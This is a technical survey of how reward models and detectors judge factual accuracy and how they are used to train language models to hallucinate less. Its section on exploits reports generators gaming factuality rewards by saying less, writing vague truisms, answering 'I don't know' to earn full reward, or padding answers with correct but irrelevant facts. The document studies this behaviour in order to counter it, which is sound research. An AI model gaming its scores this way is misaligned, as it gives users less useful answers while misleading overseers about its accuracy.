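A reward model can detect factual errors by ranking an accurate response above inaccurate ones. The factuality part of RewardBench 2 tests this with 475 prompts, most or all of them from real conversations with chatbots. Each prompt has one accurate response and three inaccurate ones, so guessing scores 25%. Some errors occurred naturally, and others came from models that Malik and colleagues told to make subtle mistakes. Two language models judged each response separately, and a response got a label only if they agreed. Malik and colleagues spot-checked the results.

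| Model (2025) | Type | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, Qwen2.5 72B | Judge that writes its verdict | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge that writes its verdict | 82.7% |
| Malik and colleagues' own, Llama 3.1 70B | Reward model | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge that writes its verdict | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge that writes its verdict | 67.4% |

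An 8-billion-parameter reward model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by nine points, so learning from preferences evidently doesn't prevent a model from recognising errors. But the choice of preference data matters. In Malik and colleagues' training runs, the Tulu preference data helped more with factuality, while the Skywork data helped more with safety and staying on topic.

The labelling method probably makes the test easier than it looks. Requiring two models to agree removes the responses that are hardest to judge, and if both models accept the same falsehood, that falsehood is labelled accurate. *RM-Bench* (2024) used human annotators instead. It planted errors in GPT-4o's answers, and the annotators checked that each original was right and that each altered version contained errors, which left only 183 of the 519 prompts.

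Newer results on RewardBench 2 aren't always comparable with those in the table. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) sets aside 100 prompts from each part of the benchmark to develop its judging instructions, which leaves 375 factuality prompts for testing.

### FenCE, a critic that explains each verdict

A single score for a long answer doesn't show the generator which claim was wrong. FenCE judges one claim at a time against documents and writes a short critique before its label. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, built its training data from public datasets in which people had already labelled the claims:

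1. Llama 3 70B wrote a critique of each claim and then labelled it supported, contradictory or unverified.
2. If its label matched the human one, the critique became training data. This worked for 77.2% of the examples.
3. The model also looked for new documents with a search engine, Wikipedia and a knowledge graph. It kept them if they led it to the same label as the human one, which gave 54.1% of the examples new documents.

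The first test concerns the detector alone. The table shows balanced accuracy on the ten datasets then in LLM-AggreFact.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 66.4% |
| Fine-tuned on the human labels | 71.8% |
| With critiques | 73.7% |
| With critiques and new documents (FenCE) | 74.7% |

FenCE matched MiniCheck and came close to GPT-4. The critiques seem to add 1.9 points, but step 2 also removed every example on which Llama 3 70B disagreed with the human label. Xie and colleagues suspect that many of those examples were partly supported claims wrongly labeled as factual. On WiCE, where over half of the examples are only partly supported, the score rose from 64.6% to 71.7%. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the filtered labels without critiques, which would have separated the effect of the critiques from that of the filtering.

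To train a generator, Xie and colleagues first used FenCE to edit responses. When FenCE rejected a claim, they asked the generator whether the claim was factual, without giving it any documents. They deleted the claim if the generator output "unknown" and corrected it otherwise. This was meant to avoid training the generator to state facts it hadn't stored, which earlier research had found can increase hallucination. They then used FenCE to score the original and revised responses by their share of factual claims, and trained the generator on the highest-scoring ones, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO.

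In biographies written by Llama 3 8B, the average number of true claims rose from 17.8 to 20.4, and the average number of false claims fell from 17.2 to 10.8. The share of true claims rose from 51.0% to 65.4%. The trained generator wrote less about little-known people and refused more often to describe them, but wrote more about famous ones. Correcting every false claim, including those about facts the generator didn't know, gave 64.4%, so the deletions made only a small difference.

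### FG-PRM and six types of planted error

When an answer is a chain of steps, a reward model can score each step. Researchers call this a process reward model, and one that scores only the whole solution an outcome reward model. Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, trained six process reward models on solutions to mathematical problems, each for one type of error:

- contradicting the problem;
- contradicting an earlier step;
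- ignoring an instruction;
- miscalculating;
- stating a false fact;
- inventing something that nobody can verify.

Llama 3 70B planted the errors. It first decided whether a step could contain the type at all, since a line of pure arithmetic has no real-world fact to falsify. It then wrote a faulty version of the step, guided by two worked examples. This expanded 700 solutions from each of two datasets to 12,000. The combined score for a solution is:

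> Score = Σ over types, Σ over steps, log P(step is free of this type of error)

The paper also defines this probability the other way round, as the chance that a step contains the error, but its worked example only makes sense with the definition above. Li, Luo and Du say that a solution's length doesn't affect the score, because a correct step adds almost nothing. That is true only if the probabilities for correct steps are very close to 1. If each of the six models gives every correct step 0.95, five extra correct steps lower the score by 1.5. A single rating of 0.07 from one model, which marks a step as almost certainly wrong, lowers it by 2.7.

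The six models beat prompted GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku at detecting contradictions of the problem or of earlier steps, but did worse at detecting false facts and fabrications. Both results held on planted errors and on natural errors that people had labelled in ChatGPT's solutions. Li, Luo and Du attribute the prompted models' advantage to their size and greater knowledge of the world. Training on planted errors can teach a small model to compare a step with the text before it, but can't teach it facts that it never stored.

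FG-PRM was also used to choose among 64 solutions that Llama 3 70B wrote for each problem. On the harder of the two datasets, its choice was right 57% of the time. A single process reward model trained on the same planted errors, but without labels for their types, reached 54%, and taking the most common answer reached 48%. Labelling the types may have helped, but FG-PRM also combines six models instead of using one. Llama 3 70B was left unchanged, so these results are evidence only about selecting solutions.

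### A yes-or-no reward from retrieved evidence

Chen, Asai and colleagues, whose general-quality judge made long answers less accurate, designed a much simpler reward for factual accuracy in October 2025. They call it a binary retrieval-augmented reward:

1. Before training, a program searches the web and stores up to ten pages for each prompt.
2. The generator writes an answer, and a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from those pages.
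3. Qwen3-32B compares the whole answer with the passages. The reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none.

The corrupted Curie passage would get 0 if the search finds a page that dates her Chemistry prize to 1911. An invented "Radium Crown of Warsaw" would probably get 1, because no web page contradicts it. But a true claim isn't penalised when the search finds no support for it. Checking the answer without splitting it into claims also made training two to four times as fast.

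The table compares this reward with VeriScore, which, like FActScore, gives the share of an answer's claims that documents support. Both experiments used GRPO.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | False claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% |
| VeriScore as reward | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% |

The two rewards did about equally well on long answers. The binary reward did much better on short ones, mostly because the model trained with it often answered "I don't know", which contradicts nothing and so receives the full reward. On PopQA, a set of questions that often concern obscure subjects, the model gave this answer 55% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, while the published rates imply that right ones fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required a guess, the model was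 as accurate as before training, so training hadn't erased the facts.

### The judge in self-improving pretraining

Developers normally apply factuality rewards after a model has learned to follow instructions. Tan and colleagues, at Meta, applied them during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue ordinary text. They cut a document in two and had the generator write 16 continuations of the first part, each 128 tokens long. A stronger model scored the continuations, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a preference pair for direct preference optimization (DPO).

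The factuality judge is GPT-OSS-120B with a prompt and no extra training. It reads the first part of the document, the original continuation and the generator's version. The prompt tells it to treat the original as true, to use its own knowledge as well, and to ignore style and oddities of plot. It then picks one of three labels:

| Label | Reward | Possible continuation of "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903" |
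|---|---|---|
| No hallucination | 1 | "and in Chemistry in 1911" |
| Possible hallucination | 0.5 | "and celebrated with a quiet cup of tea" |
| Definite hallucination | 0 | "and in Chemistry in 1921" |

Tan and colleagues add a score for general quality to this reward.

The training data for a separate quality judge, based on Llama 3.1 8B, came from Llama 3.3 70B, which rewrote original continuations to include factual mistakes or unsafe content. The judge saw each original alongside its corrupted version, in both orders, and GRPO rewarded it for picking the original. Before training, models tended to pick whichever continuation seemed more complete. Training raised the judge's accuracy from about chance to over 90%, but the test text was corrupted by the same method as the training text, so the judge may have learned to recognise how Llama 3.3 70B rewrites a passage.

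Tan and colleagues tried several prompts on 200 documents, with and without the original continuation as a reference, to see what it adds. The table shows the results for the wording they chose.

| Share labelled "definite hallucination" | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text, no reference | 2.0% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| Model's text, no reference | 43.4% | 53.0% | 9.5% |
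| Model's text, with reference | 62.5% | 54.8% | 24.7% |

All three judges found more errors with the reference. Tan and colleagues conclude, based partly on their own reading of the verdicts, that the reference makes judging more accurate, but their published numbers only weakly support this. They used GPT-4o's labels as the standard. Averaged over all the prompts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with these labels 72.3% of the time without the reference and 73.2% with it, while the Llama model's agreement rose from 37.5% to 54.8%. Agreement with GPT-4o is also different from accuracy, since a judge could flag more text simply because it treats any difference from the reference as an error.

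The first row gives a better reason to use a reference. Without one, GPT-OSS-120B reported definite errors in a fifth of the original texts, ten times as many as GPT-4o. Most of these were probably false alarms, though web pages do contain some mistakes. A reference could prevent many false alarms by confirming facts that the judge doesn't know. But as with any grounding document, mistakes in the reference carry over into the judgments.

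The prompt's wording had an even larger effect. With the reference supplied, GPT-4o flagged definite hallucinations in 94% of the model's texts under the strictest wording and 44% under the most lenient.

### How a generator exploits the score

A generator can often raise its factuality score without learning anything, most easily by saying less, because an answer with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, the generator wrote very short, uninformative answers. A penalty three times as strong prevented this.

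With the binary reward, Qwen3-8B's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6 on average. The number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after), so the model had mostly dropped wrong claims.

Generators can also be vague. After training with VeriScore, Qwen3-8B tended to write general, trivially true statements. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a model judges how helpful answers are, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with a fall to 53.9 under the binary reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues conclude that an all-or-nothing reward is harder to exploit. Their stopping rule may have contributed to the difference, because they ended training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of their general ability tests, including AlpacaEval. The VeriScore run lost 23% on AlpacaEval, so either the rule didn't apply to that run or the loss came too suddenly for it to prevent.

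A third exploit is to give correct facts that don't answer the question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026; first released in August 2025) describes a generator in training that was asked who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that few details were available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

### The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*

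Chen, Kulikov and colleagues designed a reward with one term against each exploit:

> Reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × B

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that VeriScore marks as supported. B is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

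The table shows the value of the first term, with and without a relevance bonus of 0.1, for answers about the dates of Curie's prizes. Its values are based on the assumption that only correct answers to the question beat the reference.

| Answer | Binary reward | F / (T + 1) | With relevance bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "She won a Nobel Prize" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both prizes, with 1921 (3 of 4 claims true) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
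| Both prizes, with the right years | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Twenty true facts about radium | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Right years and sixteen more true facts about the prizes | 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added 1 to T to avoid dividing by zero, but this also favours longer answers and gives no reward for saying nothing. The bonus is large enough to separate two equally long answers, but not to make the short correct answer score higher than the facts about radium.

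Llama 3.1 8B was trained with five versions of the reward, the last of which gives more weight to detail. The table shows averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers.

| Reward | True claims | True claims per answer | False claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
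| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Judged only on accuracy and detail, the second trained version looks best, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 36.9% of the time. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues read the answers more closely, they found them padded with general facts of little relevance. Rewarding relevance instead of detail fixed this, but the share of true claims was 6.4 points lower.

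The headline result, a fall in the hallucination rate from 55.0% to 31.9% (23.1 points), comes from rewarding accuracy and relevance together. Setting λ to 0 removes the term for detail. DPO reduced the rate almost as much, to 32.2%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time, so people who want useful answers would probably have been less happy with it. The advantage of online reinforcement learning over DPO was therefore mainly in the quality of the answers.

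The relevance term also makes it harder to compare VeriScore with the binary reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe their VeriScore reward without such a term, and a version with one might have lost much less on AlpacaEval.

### Evidence about the detector and evidence about the generator

A lower hallucination rate doesn't show that the reward model's scores were correct. Xie and colleagues tested their detector against human labels, as did Li, Luo and Du, but Tan and colleagues relied on GPT-4o's labels and their own reading. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used VeriScore, which came from earlier work, and didn't have people check the results, citing an estimated cost of $4 per response.

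The generator's improvement should also be measured with a judge that wasn't used in training. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained with Qwen3-32B as the verifier and measured hallucination with GPT-4.1 models. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained with a faster version of VeriScore and tested with the original, which runs on different models. Switching models guards against the quirks of one model, but less well against the quirks of the scoring method.

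Tan and colleagues mostly used GPT-OSS-120B for both. They report that their generator's average factuality score rose from 42.3 to 57.6. The score rose by 27 points on ordinary web text, where the test and training prompts were the same. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions that needs no judge, it rose by 5 points on one measure and 7 on the other. The generator improved, but probably by less than the average suggests. Oddly, the untrained Llama 3.1 8B averages 26.3, far below the untrained 1.4-billion-parameter model, although it does better on TruthfulQA. Its low average comes mostly from the judge's comparisons on HaluEval, which may measure something other than accuracy.

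Replacing only the detector in a training setup is a more direct test of whether better detection leads to better writing. When Xie and colleagues replaced an untrained Llama 3 judge with FenCE and its search tools, the generator's share of true claims rose from 52.5% to 56.3% with supervised fine-tuning, and from 58.5% to 60.9% with a simple form of preference training. Some of this gain could be due to the search tools. Tan and colleagues compared judges of general quality in the same way. After training with their 8-billion-parameter judge, the model's text beat the original model's text 72.1% of the time. Training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge raised this to 84.3%, but GPT-OSS-120B also judged these comparisons.

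Malik and colleagues ran the largest comparison, though mostly on mathematics, coding and following instructions. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 predicted the quality of the chosen answers well (a correlation of 0.87), and the factuality part was the best predictor. The scores were less useful for predicting the results of training. When 17 reward models supplied rewards for PPO, those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good generators. Some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the generator, because they were built on a different model from the generator or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the finished reward model.

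## How much of the gain comes from learned error patterns and how much from reasoning

If developers use a detector as a reward model and it relies on error patterns, a generator can easily fool it. They therefore need to know what the detector learned in training, as well as how much its score rose.

### Four versions of one model

The cleanest test would compare four versions of the same base model: untrained and trained, each answering directly and after reasoning. All four would judge texts about facts that never appear in the training data. If no training text mentions Marie Curie, a detector that starts to catch the wrong date of her second prize can't have learned the date in training. That leaves several other explanations:

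- It learned an error pattern, such as that the last year in a sentence is usually the wrong one.
- It learned the annotators' conventions, such as marking "1921" rather than "in 1921".
- It learned the output format, or how often to report an error.
- It got better at using a date that it had already stored.

Texts about invented people can isolate the effect of learned error patterns. Suppose a passage gives 1874 as the birth year of a fictional poet, Edda Marlin, and a model changes it to 1884 the same way it corrupted the training texts. No detector can have stored her birth year, so one that reliably tells the two versions apart must be using a pattern.

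Measuring how much reasoning adds requires training two detectors, one that reasons and one that gives only a verdict, on the same examples with the same method. Filtering the reasoning data can make the examples differ. For *ThinknCheck* (2026), a small fact-checker that reasons, GPT-4o-mini wrote reasoning for about 30,400 claims, and a filter kept only the 24,100 for which GPT-4o-mini's verdict matched the label. A fair comparison would train the verdict-only detector on the labels of those 24,100 claims, because the discarded claims probably include many that are hard or mislabelled.

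### What the RL4HS scores can and can't separate

The experiments on RL4HS, the detector trained to reason with reinforcement learning, come close to this design. The table gives average span-F1 on RAGTruth for the two sizes of Qwen2.5 that Su and colleagues used.

| Version | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answers directly | 16.0 | 29.4 |
| Untrained, prompted to reason | 16.2 | 27.3 |
| Fine-tuned, answers directly | 50.1 | 55.4 |
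| Trained to reason with reinforcement learning | 55.9 | 58.3 |

Fine-tuning without reasoning accounts for 34.1 of the 39.9 points the 7B model gained (85%), and for 90% of the 14B model's gain. A reasoning prompt had no effect on the untrained 7B model and slightly hurt the untrained 14B model. The fine-tuned 14B model scored almost the same as the 7B model trained to reason, so doubling the model's size helped about as much as the reasoning training.

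The large gain from fine-tuning may come partly from learning what the annotators counted as an error, rather than from learning error patterns. RAGTruth supplies a source for every response, so a detector doesn't need stored facts, but it does need the annotators' definition of an error, which the prompts for the untrained models didn't explain. The untrained 7B model found only 12% of the text that the annotators had marked, and fine-tuning raised this to 47%. A prompt with the annotators' rules and some examples might have produced part of that increase, but Su and colleagues didn't test one.

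The last step in the table adds reasoning and changes the training method. RL4HS also used CAPO, the variant of GRPO that gives correct passages less weight. With ordinary GRPO, the 7B model scored 54.2, which reduces its lead over fine-tuning from 5.8 points to 4.1.

Su and colleagues show that combining reinforcement learning with written reasoning beats ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute the improvement to the reasoning, but they report no detector trained with reinforcement learning to answer directly, and none fine-tuned on written reasoning. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning alone.

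### Evidence on the missing control

Other projects have trained the same model with and without reasoning, though on different tasks. *CoVerRL* (2026) did so with a 1.7-billion-parameter model that checks answers to math problems. Without reasoning, the model's outputs shrank to just "correct" or "wrong" within 100 training steps, and its accuracy stayed lower throughout. The lower accuracy is good evidence that reasoning helps a model check mathematics. The result may not carry over to factual errors, because a model can work out whether a calculation is right but can't work out the year of Curie's prize by reasoning alone.

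*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model as the smaller RL4HS, to use software tools. One measure of tool hallucination, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, rose from 34.8 to 41.4 when the model learned to act directly and to 90.2 when it learned to reason first. The experiment doesn't test detection, but it compares reinforcement learning with and without reasoning, which the RL4HS paper doesn't do, and it shows that the reasoning step can have a much larger effect than reinforcement learning by itself.

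The closest evidence on RAGTruth comes from the self-play experiments that trained an error writer against a detector. In those experiments, Qwen2.5-7B improved with reinforcement learning even when it answered directly, and it still scored higher than the version that reasoned (80.5 against 74.3). Those scores are for yes-or-no verdicts, which may need less reasoning than locating a span. But LettuceDetect, which marks spans without writing any reasoning, did about as well as the 14B version of RL4HS, so a detector evidently doesn't have to write out its reasoning to reach this level on RAGTruth.

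Reasoning may matter more before a model has learned the task. Dong and colleagues tested ordinary and reasoning versions of two newer models that had not been trained on RAGTruth.

| Model | Ordinary version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36.2 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 26.5 | 44.8 |

The reasoning versions did much better than their counterparts, whereas Qwen2.5 did not improve much when prompted to reason. The two versions of each model differ in all of their later training, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Still, general training in reasoning seems to help a detector more than a prompt to "think step by step" does.

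### How the HALUCHECK benchmark plants its errors

RAGTruth can't show how much a detector relies on stored facts, because it always supplies a document. The HALUCHECK benchmark by Qiu and colleagues mostly tests detectors without a document. It contains 42,980 items in English and Chinese, nearly all of them pairs of a correct text and a corrupted one.

| Part | English | Chinese | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
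| Real subjects | 18,024 | 8,922 | Wikipedia passages and answers to questions |
| Invented subjects | 500 | 500 | Encyclopedia entries about things that don't exist |
| Agents | 6,743 | 8,291 | Records of models planning and using tools |

Qiu and colleagues first checked which details models get wrong in their own writing. Numbers and dates had high error rates, and so, to a lesser extent, did people and man-made objects. They then chose three kinds of planted error: crediting something to the wrong person or place, changing a number, and inventing a detail. The procedure for Wikipedia passages was as follows:

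1. A program finds the names, dates and numbers in a passage and selects 10%, 25% or 60% of them.
2. One of three models (Qwen3.5, GLM-4.7 or Llama 4 Maverick) changes the selected details. Its instructions call for obvious, moderate or subtle errors.
3. All three models score the result for qualities such as fluency and whether the change is really false. The text stays in the benchmark only if all three scores are high enough.

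People then checked 100 items from each subset. About 98% of the changes to text were valid, compared with 92% for English agent records and 84% for Chinese ones.

On average, the 14 tested models flagged 87.5% of texts with obvious errors, 76.7% with moderate errors and 81.6% with subtle ones. Subtle texts may be easier to flag than moderate ones because some contain an invented detail as well as changed facts. One such text, about the song "There! I've Said It Again", has five altered details and a made-up citation of *Variety* magazine, and a model needs to notice only one of these six errors to give the right verdict.

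Qiu and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well. For Qwen3-8B-Base, perplexity was nearly the same on the corrupted and clean Chinese texts (16.74 against 16.67), but about 10% higher on the corrupted English texts than on the clean ones (12.14 against 11.05). They consider both pairs close. The English gap could still help a detector that has learned to flag unusual wording, but it may also reflect factual knowledge, since a model trained on the facts should predict false statements less well.

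### Results for models without extra training

The table shows English results on texts about real subjects. An "uncertain" verdict earns half a point, so a model that always gives it would have 50% accuracy. The fourth column, derived from the published scores, excludes "uncertain" verdicts.

| Model | Accuracy | "Uncertain" | Accuracy of its other verdicts | Span-F1 | Found errors it corrected |
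|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 16.6% | 92% | 73.0 | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 0.9% | 82% | 60.1 | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 8.5% | 74% | 47.0 | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 15.8% | 75% | 42.9 | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3% | 55.6% | 84% | 42.6 | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.5% | 15.6% | 66% | 25.3 | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.1% | 18.0% | 60% | 22.4 | 20.8% |
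| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 0.3% | 54% | 25.4 | 15.0% |

When GPT-5 Mini gave a definite answer, it was right 84% of the time, a higher rate than GPT-5.4's, although its overall accuracy was mediocre. Qwen3-8B almost always gave a definite answer and did little better than guessing. The span-F1 here is based on matching errors, as judged by another model, rather than matching characters, so it isn't comparable with the RAGTruth scores.

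Recall on invented subjects can be misleading. On the English texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a recall of only 53.4%, compared with 95.9% for Qwen3-8B. But Gemini accepted none of these texts, answering "uncertain" for 93.2% and flagging the other 6.8%, while Qwen3-8B accepted 3%. This part of the benchmark has no correct texts, so a model that flags everything would have perfect recall. Given Qwen3-8B's weak results on real subjects, its high recall probably comes more from a tendency to flag texts than from skill at recognising inventions.

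Agent records were harder. In a typical example, a database returns 5 and the agent reports 8. Stored facts don't help here, because the evidence is in the record itself. GPT-5.4 had the best accuracy in English, at 72.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best in Chinese, at 64.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored exactly 50% in Chinese with no "uncertain" verdicts, which is what it would get by flagging every record.

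Qiu and colleagues tested whether planted errors are a reasonable substitute for natural ones by giving the same 14 models 400 texts from collections of natural errors. Accuracy on planted and natural errors correlated at 0.95 for English text and 0.87 for Chinese text, but at only 0.17 for English agent records. The text results are strong evidence that the benchmark sensibly ranks models that weren't trained on it. They don't cover models trained on its planted errors, which could improve on those errors without improving on natural ones.

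### Thinking, web search and fine-tuning tested separately

Qiu and colleagues tested three ways to improve a detector, and they present the gains in charts rather than giving exact figures.

*Training Language Models to Detect Factual Errors in Text* compares five Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. With it on, the models located and corrected more errors in texts about real subjects. Nothing else about the models changed, so the comparison isolates the effect of reasoning. In the published examples, the models mostly use reasoning to recall a relevant fact, such as which university employs a certain professor. Reasoning also made the models flag more of the invented subjects and answer "uncertain" less often. This could be good judgement, since a model can sensibly suspect that a kingdom it has never heard of doesn't exist, or it could be overconfidence. The test can't distinguish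 the two because it includes no correct texts about obscure subjects.

Adding web search results generally helped more than thinking did. Weaker models gained the most, though they could still do worse than the best models without search. The test texts come from Wikipedia and public question sets, so a search may well return the original sentence. The result still suggests that missing facts limited the Qwen3 models more than a lack of reasoning did.

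Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B were fine-tuned on 5,000 texts at a time, with separate training sets for Chinese text, English text and English agent records. Both models got better at detecting, locating and correcting errors on the benchmark's own test set. The reasoning section of the training answers was empty, so the models learned to answer without reasoning first.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the fine-tuning gain mainly to an "enhanced ability to capture hallucination patterns". They reason that the models can't have learned the relevant facts during training, because the training and test texts share no knowledge. That rules out new facts as the cause, but it doesn't show that error patterns are responsible. Fine-tuning could also have taught the models to use facts they had already stored, or to stop giving the same verdict too often. Qwen3-8B started close to chance, so it had a lot of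 room to improve in either way.

Tests on other datasets give the explanation some support. The fine-tuned models improved substantially on C-Faith, a set of Chinese questions, but got worse on AgentHallu, a collection of agent records, and on English answers based on HaluEval. If the models had only become better at using their stored facts, they should have improved in English too. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the errors and contexts in these datasets differ from those in the training data. The perplexity gap may also explain the results, since it gave the English training texts a cue that the Chinese ones mostly lacked, but nobody has tested this.

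The same three models corrupted the training and test texts, so learning patterns in their edits could help on the test. Qiu and colleagues could check for such patterns by training a small classifier with no stored facts on the same data, or by fine-tuning on altered pairs about invented subjects. They report neither experiment, so their attribution of the gain remains a plausible interpretation.

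### InFi-Check and its nine kinds of planted error

In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) trained a detector, InFi-Checker, to find faithfulness errors in summaries and explain its verdicts. They compared several versions of the training data. They planted the errors using nine strategies, which could give the following results for a text about the Curies.

| Error type | Strategy | Example |
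|---|---|---|
| Predicate | Swap a relation | She declined the Chemistry prize |
| Predicate | State a prediction as fact | "May win again" becomes "won again" |
| Entity | Swap a name | Pierre Curie won the Chemistry prize |
| Entity | Shorten a phrase too much | "The first woman to win" becomes "the first to win" |
| Circumstance | Swap times or places | Chemistry in 1903 and Physics in 1911 |
| Co-reference | Swap a pronoun | "He won the Chemistry prize" |
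| Co-reference | Merge two sentences | Marie Curie, who died in 1906, won two prizes (Pierre died in 1906) |
| Discourse link | Reverse an order or a cause | She won for Physics after winning for Chemistry |
| Extrinsic | Add an unsupported detail | She celebrated with 300 guests |

Language models wrote a summary of each news or encyclopedia article, found the evidence for every sentence, and rewrote any sentence that lacked support. GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet then planted one error, explaining the change as it did so. This produced 15,660 training examples from 1,263 articles, including 3,489 examples without a planted error. Annotators found no problem in 78 of 100 sampled examples. The most common problem, found in 11 examples, was a mistake in a sentence that was supposed to be correct.

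Bai and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to create two versions of InFi-Checker. For each sentence of a summary, the model was trained to write the evidence, whether the document supports the sentence, the reason with any correction, and the error type. The table gives balanced accuracy for the Qwen version. Guessing among the seven labels (six error types and "no error") scores about 14%.

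| Test | Labels | InFi-Checker | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own test | Seven | 92.3% | 49.1% | 64.7% |
| Own strategies, errors by DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seven | 81.5% | – | 44.2% |
| Own test | Two | 93.5% | – | 90.0% |
| FRANK | Two | 77.2% | 76.5% | 74.8% |
| FRANK | Seven | 38.7% | – | 31.8% |

The 43-point lead over GPT-5 comes from a test that uses InFi-Check's own strategies and requires the exact error type. On FRANK, which contains natural errors, the lead is 0.7 points. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because on FRANK the models only have to decide whether a summary contains an error. Using fewer labels can shrink a lead considerably. On the same test items, InFi-Checker's lead over GPT-4o falls from about 28 points with seven labels to 3.5 with two.

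Much of the gain from training comes from knowing the labels. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 38 of the 64 co-reference errors entity errors, which is a reasonable description of a sentence that refers to the wrong person. But the prompted models also missed some errors entirely. GPT-4o labelled as correct 18 of the 30 errors that reversed an order or a cause.

InFi-Checker lost about 11 points when a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, planted the errors. Its score stayed high, which partly supports Bai and colleagues' conclusion that it learned the logic of the errors rather than one writer's habits. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 followed the same nine strategies for planting errors. On FRANK's natural errors, InFi-Checker's seven-label accuracy was less than half of its score on planted ones. This measure penalises every model, because some FRANK summaries contain several errors and a model usually gives just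 one label. GPT-4o's score also halved. Still, InFi-Checker recognised 97% of the unsupported details in its own test and only 10.5% of those in FRANK, so it probably learned what such details look like when a model plants them.

### The same examples with less to write

Bai and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the same examples with only two labels, "hallucinated" and "no error". The table compares this two-label version with the full version and with two prompts for the untrained model. The last column averages macro F1 over six other datasets, mostly of model-written claims.

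| Version of Qwen3-8B | Own test | FRANK | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, yes-or-no prompt | 51.2 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Untrained, prompt with the full format and an example | 46.8 | 71.0 | 72.5 |
| Fine-tuned on two labels | 82.7 | 72.0 | 69.9 |
| Fine-tuned on the full format | 93.5 | 80.8 | 83.7 |

The results of fine-tuning on two labels are the clearest sign of learned error patterns in these studies. The score rose by more than 30 points on errors planted the same way as in training, didn't change on FRANK, and fell by almost four points on the other datasets. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper's tables give conflicting scores for the model before fine-tuning, but the lack of gain elsewhere doesn't depend on those scores.

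The full format improved the results everywhere, although prompting the untrained model with the same format didn't help. The 80.8 on FRANK comes from a different table than the 77.2 above, and the paper gives contradictory descriptions of how the two were scored. Even the lower figure is well above the two-label version's score. On the six other datasets, the full version scored slightly below GPT-5 (85.9) but above the small checkers MiniCheck (81.4) and ClearCheck (79.4).

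Bai and colleagues conclude that the detailed error types are key to generalisation. Their experiment shows that models generalise better when trained on richer answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the error types, because the richer answers also include evidence, reasons and corrections.

In a second, more specific experiment, the researchers removed parts of the written analysis from the Llama version's training and measured its accuracy on their own seven-label test.

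| What the model writes besides the error type | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Evidence, reasons and corrections, sentence by sentence | 90.9% |
| The same without reasons and corrections | 75.0% |
| The same without evidence | 69.9% |
| The same without going sentence by sentence | 61.2% |
| Reasons and corrections only | 37.0% |
| Nothing | 20.6% |

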